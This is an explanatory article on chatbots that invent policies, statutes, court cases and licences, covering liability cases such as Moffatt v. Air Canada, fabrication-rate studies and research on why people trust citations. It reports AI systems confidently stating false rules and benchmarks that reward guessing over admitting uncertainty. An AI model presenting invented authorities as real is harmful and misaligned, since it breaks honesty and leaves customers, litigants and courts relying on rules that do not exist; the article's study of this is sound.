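# Invented institutional authority in chatbot answers and who is liable for it

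## What counts as an invented authority, and who are the parties?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a chatbot is such a program with a conversational interface. Airlines and banks put chatbots on their websites to answer customers, and public bodies use them to explain permits and benefits. Many people now take a legal question to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT before they consider paying a lawyer. Chatbot answers can contain false content that reads as fluently as true content, which researchers call hallucination.

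Chatbots sometimes hallucinate a rule, such as a refund policy or a decided court case, and someone books a flight or files a brief relying on it. When the rule turns out not to exist, somebody has lost money or time, and the legal question is who bears the loss. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a running database by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, listed 1,455 court and tribunal decisions dealing with such material by 17 May 2026.

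### What the term covers

An invented authority is a policy, guideline, statute, court case or licence that an AI system presents as real but that either does not exist or does not contain what the system attributes to it. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to Florida's court rules that addresses both problems by requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

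An invented company policy was at issue in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that a reduced fare could be claimed after the journey, which the airline's real policy ruled out. A hypothetical example of an invented official guideline is a chatbot telling a landlord that ministry guidance allows a deposit of three months' rent, when the ministry has published no such guidance. In November 2025, a lawyer before the same tribunal relied on a statute called the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". Charlotin records that the tribunal found it did not exist. The best-known invented court cases come from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. An invented licence might be a registration number that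 a chatbot playing a therapist gives but no licensing board ever issued.

The term excludes many other problems with chatbot answers. Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases*, a 2026 column in a Canadian legal magazine, describes a litigant who asked a chatbot for the signs that a horse needs dental work, had it summarise a veterinarian's findings from a clinic's records, and submitted the output as proof. The output is doubtful evidence, but the term doesn't apply because no rule is involved. The term also excludes poor reasoning about a real statute, as long as the answer reports the statute's contents correctly. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?*, a help page for the public, likewise lists incorrect legal analysis separately from non-existent cases and fake legislation.

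The definition also requires that the error originated with an AI system, which courts often have to infer. CTV News' *Trans woman wins intimate images case at B.C. tribunal* reports that one member of the British Columbia tribunal named two hallmarks of AI-written submissions: they are long and repetitive, and they confidently cite irrelevant rules, wrong sections and cases that are off the point or do not exist. Such signs can mislead. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a Missouri case in Charlotin's database, a federal court did not believe that typing errors and poor eyesight explained a string of false citations, but it later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source.

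### Sources that know and sources that bind

The word "authority" covers two relationships. A doctor's judgment gives a patient a reason to believe a diagnosis. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a reason to slow down, whatever they think about safe speeds. Philosophers call the first theoretical authority and the second practical authority, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out. Unlike lawmakers, experts make no claim to obedience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) points out.

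In *Authority and Authorities*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2008) examines where rules get their force. He contrasts rules with ordinary reasons, such as his reason for eating spinach, which is that it is good for him and which would vanish if it were not. A parent who has run out of arguments about homework says "Because I said so" and expects the child to obey, convinced or not. Similarly, a lower-court judge in New York must follow *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 decision that let consumers sue a manufacturer with which they had no contract, because of where the decision came from, even if she thinks it a mistake. Schauer argues that law depends on sources in this way far more than mathematics or the natural sciences do, and he finds it telling that lawyers call the things they cite "authorities". He grants, though, that scientists also take a good deal from one another on trust.

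A reader can often test a false fact. If a chatbot gives the wrong boiling point for water, the figure may look odd, and anyone with a pan and a thermometer can check it. But only an airline's own text settles whether it accepts refund claims for 30 days or 90. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued more generally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that people benefit from an authority's decisions only if they can find out what it decided without reopening the question it was meant to settle. Other philosophers dispute how far this holds for law as a whole, where moral argument may play a part in deciding what the law is, but it is hard to dispute for a refund window or a filing deadline. Checking such a rule requires going to its source, which a fabricated citation imitates.

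A false rule also does a different kind of harm from a false fact. People weigh a fact against other considerations, but a rule from an authority they accept leads them to set some of those considerations aside. Raz calls this pre-emption. For example, an employee whose manager has assigned one task stops asking whether another would be more efficient. Someone who believes a false rule may therefore act against her own better judgment. A tenant who trusts an invented notice period gives up a flat she could have kept, and a shopkeeper who trusts an invented permission breaks the real law and may be held responsible. A false fact about the dose of a medicine can still do far more harm than either.

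Statutes and the decisions of higher courts are binding, but other kinds of authority are harder to classify. Many guidelines are not legally binding, but people follow them because of who issued them. A licence is evidence of its holder's knowledge and also gives legal permission to practise, so an invented one misleads about both. A company policy applies only to the company's dealings with its customers, and the company can choose to honour an invented policy, which nobody can do with an invented statute.

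### How a citation goes wrong

American lawyers identify a decision by the names of the parties and its location in a series of printed reports or a database. For example, "15 F.3d 1338" means volume 15 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, starting at page 1338. A further number can give the exact page that supports the argument. Any of these parts can be wrong on its own. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used real court filings to sort these errors into five types.

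| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case |
| Name mismatch | The name and the address belong to different cases | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the point | "830 F.3d at 514" becomes "830 F.3d at 511" (an error that the researchers planted) |
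| Altered quotation | The quoted words do not appear in the case | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence about courts' power to "police themselves" that is not in *Chambers v. NASCO* |
| Misstated content | The case exists but does not support the claim | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, on which the case contains nothing |

Only some of these errors amount to an invented authority. A non-existent case plainly does, and so does a case name paired with another case's citation; both are fabricated citations. An altered quotation or a misstated holding attributes to a real case something it does not contain. This line can be hard to draw for quotations. When Liu and colleagues built test material, they replaced one or two words of a quotation with synonyms, which left the meaning intact. A wrong page number on an otherwise accurate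 citation is a bad reference. Lawyers made such mistakes long before language models, and the researchers' checking software found more than ten citation typos in appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021. One citation can also combine several errors. Liu and colleagues consider misstated content the type most likely to distort the outcome of a case, which is plausible because a judge who looks up the case name will find it.

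Their classification covers only court cases, but the same errors occur with statutes. According to the column in Slaw, a man without a lawyer in a dispute over a British Columbia apartment building based his argument on six sections of the Strata Property Act. All six exist, but none contained what he claimed. By June 2026, the column's author, former litigator Tom Macintosh Zheng, had found 28 Canadian decisions that flagged AI misuse other than fictitious citations, including the one about the horse's teeth. By comparison, there were more than 166 published decisions on fake cases.

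Company policies have no volumes and seldom have page numbers, so for them the five types reduce to two. Either the policy does not exist, or it exists and the chatbot misstates it. Because policies change, a chatbot can also give an outdated version, an error the five types don't cover. It may reproduce last year's refund terms word for word, and the customer then relies on a rule that no longer exists. Charlotin's database has a category for the legal equivalent, "Outdated Advice", which includes repealed statutes and overturned cases. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case from November 2025, a lawyer's filing cited one repealed law and four fabricated cases. The type of error matters to a company because, if the correct and current policy is on its website, it can argue that the customer should have read it there.

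### The parties

The developer is the company that builds the model or general-purpose assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The deployer is the organisation that offers a chatbot to its customers or the public, as Air Canada did. The user asks the question and receives the answer. A filer is a lawyer or litigant who submits a document to a court. A litigant without a lawyer is called self-represented, or "pro se" in American usage.

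One person can hold several of these roles. Robert and Michelle Geismayr took the owners' corporation of their British Columbia condominium to the tribunal, seeking approval for alterations that a previous owner had made to their unit. They listed ten court decisions and gave a conversation with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, as the source. CTV News' *Court rulings referenced in B.C. condo dispute were AI generated* reports that nine of the ten did not exist. The couple were users of Copilot and also filers, because they submitted its list to the tribunal. Microsoft was the developer, and no separate business acted as deployer.

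Invented citations also burden people who never asked a chatbot anything. When filers do not check their citations, Liu and colleagues note, the work passes to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. Some opponents cannot do that work. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case of November 2025 in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited three fabricated cases against an opponent who had no lawyer and was in no position to expose them. The court had to investigate the citations itself, and remarked that it could have spent the time on the dispute and on other people's cases. A lawyer's own client is also a third party, having paid for a brief that may damage the case.

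The legal question differs for each party because each has a different relation to the false statement. The developer made the system that produced it and may never have dealt with the person who lost money. The deployer chose to use a chatbot to answer its own customers. The filer signed a document and asked a court to rely on it.

### The legal terms

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain other people. It usually arises from a relationship, such as that between a business and its customer. Negligence is failing to take that care and causing someone a loss as a result. Courts compare conduct with what a reasonable person or company would have done in the circumstances, so a business can make a false statement without being negligent if it took sensible steps to get the statement right.

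When the harm comes from words, the claim is usually for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which a careless false statement causes loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. A claimant in Canada must prove five things, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal listed in the Air Canada case: the speaker owed a duty of care; the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading; the speaker made it negligently; the claimant reasonably relied on it; and the reliance caused a loss. The claimant must prove these on the balance of probabilities, which means "more likely than not". Reasonable reliance means that the claimant acted on the statement and that doing so was sensible for someone in that position. A customer with no reason to doubt an airline's website will find this easier to show than a lawyer who copied a case without looking it up.

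Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Where it applies to defective products, the maker of a defective ladder that breaks is liable for the fall even if its inspections were faultless, so the parties argue about whether the ladder was defective. A developer that tested its model thoroughly therefore has a defence in negligence that may not help much under strict liability. It is also disputed whether a chatbot's answer can count as a product.

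A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct in a case, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs, or dismissal. Damages compensate the person who suffered a loss, whereas a fine punishes and deters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sanctions normally reinforce duties that already exist, so a lawyer who pays a fine has not bought permission to cite another invented case.

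Every judgment binds the parties to the dispute, but only some bind other judges. Schauer gives the example of a federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York, who must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for her own circuit, but may ignore the trial court in the neighbouring district or an appeals court elsewhere. Lawyers call the decisions she may ignore "persuasive authority". Schauer prefers "optional", because judges who cite them often show little sign of having been persuaded by their reasoning, and refer instead to the "weight of judicial opinion" or to what "most courts have held". On that account, even an invented decision from a distant court can strengthen a brief, since it adds one to the count. The same distinction limits what can be concluded from a ruling like the one against Air Canada, because a small-claims tribunal settles the dispute in front of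 it and leaves other courts free to reason differently.

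## Why do language models invent rules and cases, and how often?

A language model produces fabricated and correct citations by the same process. Developers train the model on a vast amount of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the words that come next. Patterns that recur in the text are easy to learn this way, and the form of an American case citation, with its party names, volume, series and page, recurs constantly, so models almost always reproduce it correctly.

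The content is much harder to learn. A case's volume and page depend on when the publisher printed it, and nothing about the dispute predicts them. A model can pick them up only from texts that state them, and few texts mention an ordinary case. If the details are missing, a volume number is still the likeliest thing to follow a case name, so the model outputs one. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". Everything a lawyer would expect is there, down to the pages that supposedly support the argument, but the volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

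Chatbots invent academic references in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a 2002 thesis on boosting and online algorithms, DeepSeek a 2005 thesis from Harvard and Llama a 2007 thesis from MIT. All three were plausible for a computer scientist, but Kalai's actual dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", which he wrote at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

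Results from Colombia fit this account. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* On short written answers, the models averaged 0.51 out of 1 for explaining the difference between two legal concepts, but only 0.24 for naming the judge who decided a case. Four of the ten hardest written questions asked for an article number in the same 2022 statute on conciliation. Some of the other hard questions concerned very recent rulings, which may not have been in the models' training data.

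### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and his co-authors turned this intuition into a proof. They observe that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors, because anyone can use a language model as a classifier by checking which statements it assigns high probability. They show that a model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. Where the facts follow no pattern, classification is close to guesswork, so the model must make some errors when it generates text.

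Their bound for such arbitrary facts uses the singleton rate, *sr*: the share of training examples that answer a question which the data answer nowhere else. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate *err* of a model fresh from this first stage of training satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the data. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If there are a billion training examples and 20% of them give a birthday found nowhere else, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. If *δ* is also close to zero, as it tends to be after this stage, the model will get at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

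Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts the data leave out, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Likewise, a body of text with many one-off facts probably omits many others, and a model that answers questions about those as readily as its training text would must invent the answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that errors are unavoidable for one-off details but avoidable for regularities such as grammar.

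If the argument is applied to law, models should make few errors on landmark decisions, which appear in thousands of documents, and many on routine rulings. There are so many possible wrong volume and page combinations that the second term is nearly zero. But the theorem assumes that every answer is random, and citations are not entirely random. Reporter volumes are numbered chronologically, so a model can produce a volume from the right decade, which makes a fabrication more convincing. The proof explains why a model invents citations, but because Kalai and his co-authors don't estimate the singleton rate for case law, a lawyer can't use it to predict how many to expect.

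The bound also permits a program that never hallucinates, such as one that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Its *δ* would be large, since ordinary text rarely contains "I don't know", but a customer might well prefer it. Developers train their models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false answers, so the theory needs a second part to explain why fabrications remain.

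### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks. Most of these award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model gets the highest expected score by answering every question. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. Developers who tune their models for high scores therefore also train them to guess instead of answering "I don't know".

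They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising errors accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much hallucination it explains. The 2025 paper does not compare models trained under different scoring rules, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which competes on these leaderboards. Some supporting evidence comes from experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026), in which extra training on reasoning tasks made models 24% worse on average at abstaining. This would be expected if training rewards answers and does not reward abstaining, but it does not show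 that the benchmarks are the cause.

### When the policy doesn't cover the question

Company chatbots often rely on retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents for passages that resemble the customer's question and gives them to the model along with the question. Suppose a customer asks an online shop whether she can return a personalised mug, and the returns policy doesn't mention personalised goods. The search will still find the closest passages, perhaps the 30-day rule for ordinary purchases. The model's training text also included many other shops' policies, some with special terms for custom items. From this material the model can produce a clear sentence allowing returns of personalised goods within 14 days, a rule the shop never made.

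Research on incomplete questions suggests that models readily fill in missing information. Lou and Shin report that when Yang and colleagues left necessary information out of their prompts, models assumed a value without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time. Joren and colleagues found that leading commercial models often hallucinated when given insufficient material, and that adding material made them more confident even if it was still not enough. A support bot given three nearly relevant passages is in the same position, although neither experiment tested a support bot.

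Permission to abstain helps some models far more than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on invented microbe names, with "NA" explicitly allowed as an answer. The models still classified the non-existent species in 33.6% of 11,399 responses. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%, so the choice of model may matter more than the deployer's instructions.

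Better search solves only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about grading applies equally to models with retrieval, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. A model can also misread the right document. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) tested models on questions from Thai court decisions, and in one setting gave them the sections of law that the court had applied. In that setting, commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 39% to 79%.

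Retrieval can also deliver the wrong version of a rule. In a Thai case decided in 2014, a woman claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund after her sister's death. The court refused because the law at the time did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. When researchers gave a model the amended text, it answered that the sister could claim, but the same model agreed with the court when given the older text. A support bot may instead apply an outdated rule if its document store still holds last year's policy.

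Such errors are hard to notice because the section number stays the same. On 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, 13 open-weight models scored an average of 0.45 points out of ten lower for their legal answers when they read the wrong version. Their score for citing the right sections fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Rates for American case citations

In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about federal court cases. According to Lou and Shin, the study found hallucination rates between 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. These rates are for answers to questions about cases, so they don't measure how often a chatbot fabricates a citation while drafting a document.

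Liu and colleagues measured that directly by giving the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had already found fabrications. The answers contained over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or if the name and the location didn't match. They did not count misquotations or misstated holdings, so the true rate of invented authority was probably higher.

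About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less. That may well be true of questions in general without being true of legal drafting with GPT-5.1.

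Liu's team does not establish why the rate went up. One possible reason is that newer models cite more obscure cases, which would fit the theory about rare facts. The typical case that GPT-3.5 models cited had more than 500 citations from other decisions, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o models. But the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and had the lowest fabrication rates, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation.

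GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model. The Thai researchers' November 2026 results include GPT-6.1, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Those results are much better for the strongest models, but they concern statutes. The 6.57% figure is therefore best read as the rate for a free chatbot in late 2025, and as evidence that a newer model can be worse at this task than an older one.

### Why a low rate still spoils many documents

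A court document usually contains many citations, and one fabrication is enough to get the document's author into trouble. If each citation independently has the same probability *p* of being fabricated, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one fabrication is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 citations, that chance is about 22% at GPT-4o's best rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's.

| Citations in the document | At 1.23% per citation | At 6.57% per citation | At 25% per citation |
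|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 29% | 76% |
| 10 | 12% | 49% | 94% |
| 20 | 22% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 39% | 93% | over 99.9% |

The length of a document affects the number of invented citations almost as much as the model does. According to Liu and colleagues, newer models also put more citations into each document. This offsets part of any fall in the share of citations that are invented.

Fabrications cluster, so treating them as independent is a simplification. A model that lacks cases on an obscure point of law is likely to invent several for the same document, while a brief on a famous doctrine may contain none. Suppose that half of all documents deal with familiar law and contain no fabrications, and that each citation in the other half has a 13.14% chance of being false. The average is still 6.57%, but only about 47% of documents with 20 citations would contain a fabrication, and those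 documents would average about 2.8 each. The 74% figure is therefore probably too high, and affected documents probably contain more fabrications than the independence assumption implies.

### Rates for statutes

Language models cite the wrong statutory provision more often than they make one up. Manrique and colleagues examined 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions that 15 models produced without internet access. They found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% referred to provisions that do not exist. Under the definition used here, a real statute cited for something it does not contain is also an invented authority, so the rate of invented authority is much higher than 1.6%.

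The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B, a smaller model from Nvidia. GPT-5.4 also classified the citations, including its own, which could have biased the results. However, a legal expert and two students checked a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed with GPT-5.4's verdicts on wrong or invented citations in 91% of cases, and found that it graded its own answers more harshly than those of the other models.

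The Thai results cover newer models and show a wide gap between the best and the worst. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 33 models answer 500 questions from memory and checked the cited sections against a collection of Thai statutes. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, all of which exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, invented 53%. With a search tool, all the commercial models had rates at or near zero. Most of the models that still invented many sections, at rates of up to 23.8%, never or rarely used the tool.

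These numbers show that fabrication is avoidable in finished products, but they don't carry over to case law, because a guessed section number is more likely to be real than a guessed case citation. If a code has 1,000 articles numbered in sequence, every number up to 1,000 refers to something. Accordingly, only 18% of the inventions in the Thai test were missing sections of real laws, and the rest were laws that do not exist. A case citation needs a name and a location that match, and a random combination almost never does.

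A model that cites only real sections may still cite the wrong ones. The researchers scored the overlap between the sections each model cited and those the court relied on, where 1 means a perfect match. Most commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 when answering from memory. Some of the mismatch is harmless, since models often add related provisions that the court didn't need to mention.

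### When the reference list is incomplete

Researchers need a list of what exists to measure fabrication, and any real law missing from the list looks like an invention. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked the statutes they cited against a register compiled from citations in the country's court decisions. In May 2026, the register contained about 467,000 citation records, and 15% to 21% of the models' citations were missing from it. A version rebuilt about ten weeks later contained 331 million records, and only 0.1% to 1.1% of the citations in the same answers were missing from it.

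A separate register of legislation showed which result was right. All 54 citations flagged using the smaller register were to real articles. Four were flagged using the larger register. Two of these had article numbers beyond the end of the code, one was to a real article that no court in the data had cited, and Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been to a repealed provision.

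The ranking of the models also changed, with Claude Haiku 4.5 first under the small register and third under the large one. With 100 questions, the differences between models were never statistically reliable. Agreement between studies is weak evidence if their reference lists are all incomplete, and the 15–21% figure looked credible partly because it resembled earlier published figures.

The American figures are also at risk of this problem, though less so. Liu's team extracted 27,949 citations from appellate briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them. A study that relied on CourtListener alone might therefore have classed about a tenth of human lawyers' citations as fabricated, a higher rate than GPT-5.1's. Searching Westlaw as well makes such errors much less likely.

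### Research tools, clinical guidelines and company policies

The most quoted hallucination rate for commercial legal research tools is 17% to 33%, which the UNC Law Library attributes to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. These tools use retrieval, and some vendors had advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. Ovcharov describes the figure as the share of responses with false citations, but Manrique and colleagues describe it as the share of incorrect answers. An answer can be wrong without citing anything invented, so the figure should not be compared with Liu's 6.57%. It also predates the models in the Thai test.

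The evidence is thinner for clinical guidelines. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* draws on 21 sources, only five of them empirical studies or model evaluations. They differed so much in their models, settings and definitions of hallucination that the reviewers did not combine the results into a single rate. A general medical hallucination rate also mixes false statements about diseases with false statements about what guidelines recommend, which are different errors.

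None of the studies of legal citations measured how often chatbots invent company policies, and the rates they found are a poor guide to it. Models that cite a statute are all citing the same law, but two companies using the same model could get very different error rates from their support bots, depending on what each has written down, how current the documents are and how often customers ask about something they leave out. A bot can also get a written policy wrong, as in the *Moffatt* case, where the chatbot contradicted the airline's written policy on bereavement fares.

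## Why do people believe a rule that does not exist?

It is usually sensible to believe an airline's website about the airline's own refund rules. Outsiders rarely see how these rules are made, and many real ones look arbitrary, so an odd rule is no reason for suspicion. A customer can look for the written policy, but that takes time and usually only confirms what she has already read.

Checking a stated rule is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the rule is false, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of finding out. Suppose a support bot states that changing a booking costs $30, and a customer would need 20 minutes, worth $8 to her, to find the fare conditions. If the bot gets fees wrong 5% of the time, checking saves her at most $1.50 on average, so she is better off paying the fee without checking. If she is about to spend $800 on a ticket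 because the bot has promised a refund, the same error rate makes checking worth up to $40. At a 1% error rate, checking would be worth at most $8, the value of the time it takes. A more accurate bot therefore gives customers less reason to check, which leaves them less prepared when it does invent a rule.

A customer can't know how often a chatbot is wrong, but she can think about the company's motives. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) quotes Warren Mueller's 1970 suggestion that tenants may see no logic in a landlord filling a lease with legally worthless words. A customer may likewise reason that an airline would not let its chatbot promise money the airline doesn't owe. That inference works for text that someone at the company wrote or approved, but not for a chatbot's answer, which nobody at the company chose.

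### Obedience and uniforms

The best-known research on deference is about obeying commands. In 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported an experiment in which a man in a laboratory coat told 40 men to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 26 of the men continued to the highest setting. Milgram did not compare them with a group that took the same orders from someone without a scientist's standing, and later critics questioned how many of the men believed the shocks were real. The experiment also tested obedience rather than belief, since the men could obey an order they thought was wrong, whereas a customer who accepts an invented refund rule thinks it is true.

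Leonard Bickman's 1974 study comes closer, since a uniform, like a citation, is a sign of authority that anyone can copy. His assistants asked pedestrians in Brooklyn to do things such as pick up a paper bag or give a stranger a dime for a parking meter. People complied more often when the assistant was dressed as a guard than as a milkman or in ordinary clothes, even when the guard did not stay to watch. Students who only imagined the situation did not expect the uniform to matter, which suggests that people underestimate the influence of such signs. The requests were small, though, and a guard's uniform may carry a threat that a citation lacks.

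### Citations that few people open

A citation can persuade readers by letting them verify the answer, and it may also persuade readers who never check it. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a psychological theory that predicts the second effect: people who lack the motivation or mental energy to work through a text judge it by simple signs, such as its length. The paper cites a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people granted a request as readily for an empty reason as for a real one, and a 2021 study by Liu that found the same for explanations from a decision-making AI system.

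Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested the idea on chatbot answers in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). Each of their 303 participants typed ten questions into a website, which passed them to ChatGPT and displayed up to three sentences of the reply. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five bracketed numbers that each showed a web address when hovered over. For 87 of the 197 who saw citations, the addresses came from other participants' questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

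Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. The ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 2.3 points, and citations raised average trust by less than a fifth of that.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* states in its abstract that the increase in trust held even for random citations, but the figures in its supplement make this doubtful. Relevant citations added 0.39 points. Random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones, or about 0.13 above no citation. The researchers report no overall test of whether that 0.13-point difference differs from zero, and with roughly 900 ratings in one group and 1,064 in the other, it could well be due to chance. They also analysed 3,040 ratings as if they were independent, although each person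 gave ten, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

Participants checked the addresses for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%, although they only had to move the mouse to do so. They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, perhaps because they already doubted those answers or because checking made them doubtful. When they checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, no higher than for answers with no citation. After seeing an irrelevant address, they still trusted the chatbot's later answers as much as before.

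Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 4,927 people to match the US adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control reduces crime. One group saw clickable references, and another saw the same text without them, with about 800 people in each. References raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of the usual variation between ratings. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

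Li and Aral also report that references raised trust even when they were wrong or invented. They tested this with seven of the answers, sometimes replacing one link with a dead or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.021 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The finding is narrower than the abstract suggests, because only one link per answer was bad and the text stayed the same. It is consistent with readers not opening links, but it does not establish that people would believe an answer whose only support was an invented source.

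Better evidence came by accident. The researchers left two questions out of the comparison because Google's answers to them were faulty. One asked about government policy to fight inflation, and Google's system listed measures against deflation, including higher public spending and lower taxes. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer, even though that title revealed the mistake. This was one question out of nine, so it illustrates the danger but can't show how large it is.

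Signs of doubt affected trust more than references did. Li and Aral showed another group answers with coloured highlighting on either the doubtful statements alone or both the doubtful and the well-supported ones. On average, this group's trust was 0.157 points lower than that of people who saw no highlighting. Within the group, trust was 0.338 points lower when only the doubtful statements were coloured than when both kinds were. A chatbot that invents a policy usually gives no such signal, so its users see nothing to offset the confident wording.

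### When people do search

Nahar and colleagues tested whether search results help people spot false answers. They had three language models write a correct, a subtly false and an absurd answer to each of a set of general questions. On swallowing gum, for instance, the subtly false answer was that gum can often block the intestines, and the absurd one was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter. The 560 participants rated nine answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search.

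| Type of answer | No search results | Results supplied | Participant searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Absurd | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated subtly false answers only 0.32 points below correct ones. When they searched for themselves, the gap grew to 0.74, but they still rated the subtly false answers above the midpoint of the scale. People who enjoy hard thinking, as measured by a questionnaire, were better at recognising absurd answers but no better at recognising subtle errors, though they were more confident in their ratings.

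Invented rules are probably harder to detect than these errors. About 91% of the search results in the experiment contained a correct answer, so participants could read it and compare. There is usually no web page stating that a particular airline policy or court case does not exist. Someone who searches for an invented case finds either nothing or real cases with similar names, and has to infer that the case does not exist. That inference is unsafe with a free archive such as CourtListener, which Liu and colleagues found lacks some real cases. Nahar and colleagues also cite work by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online to evaluate misinformation could make people more likely to believe it.

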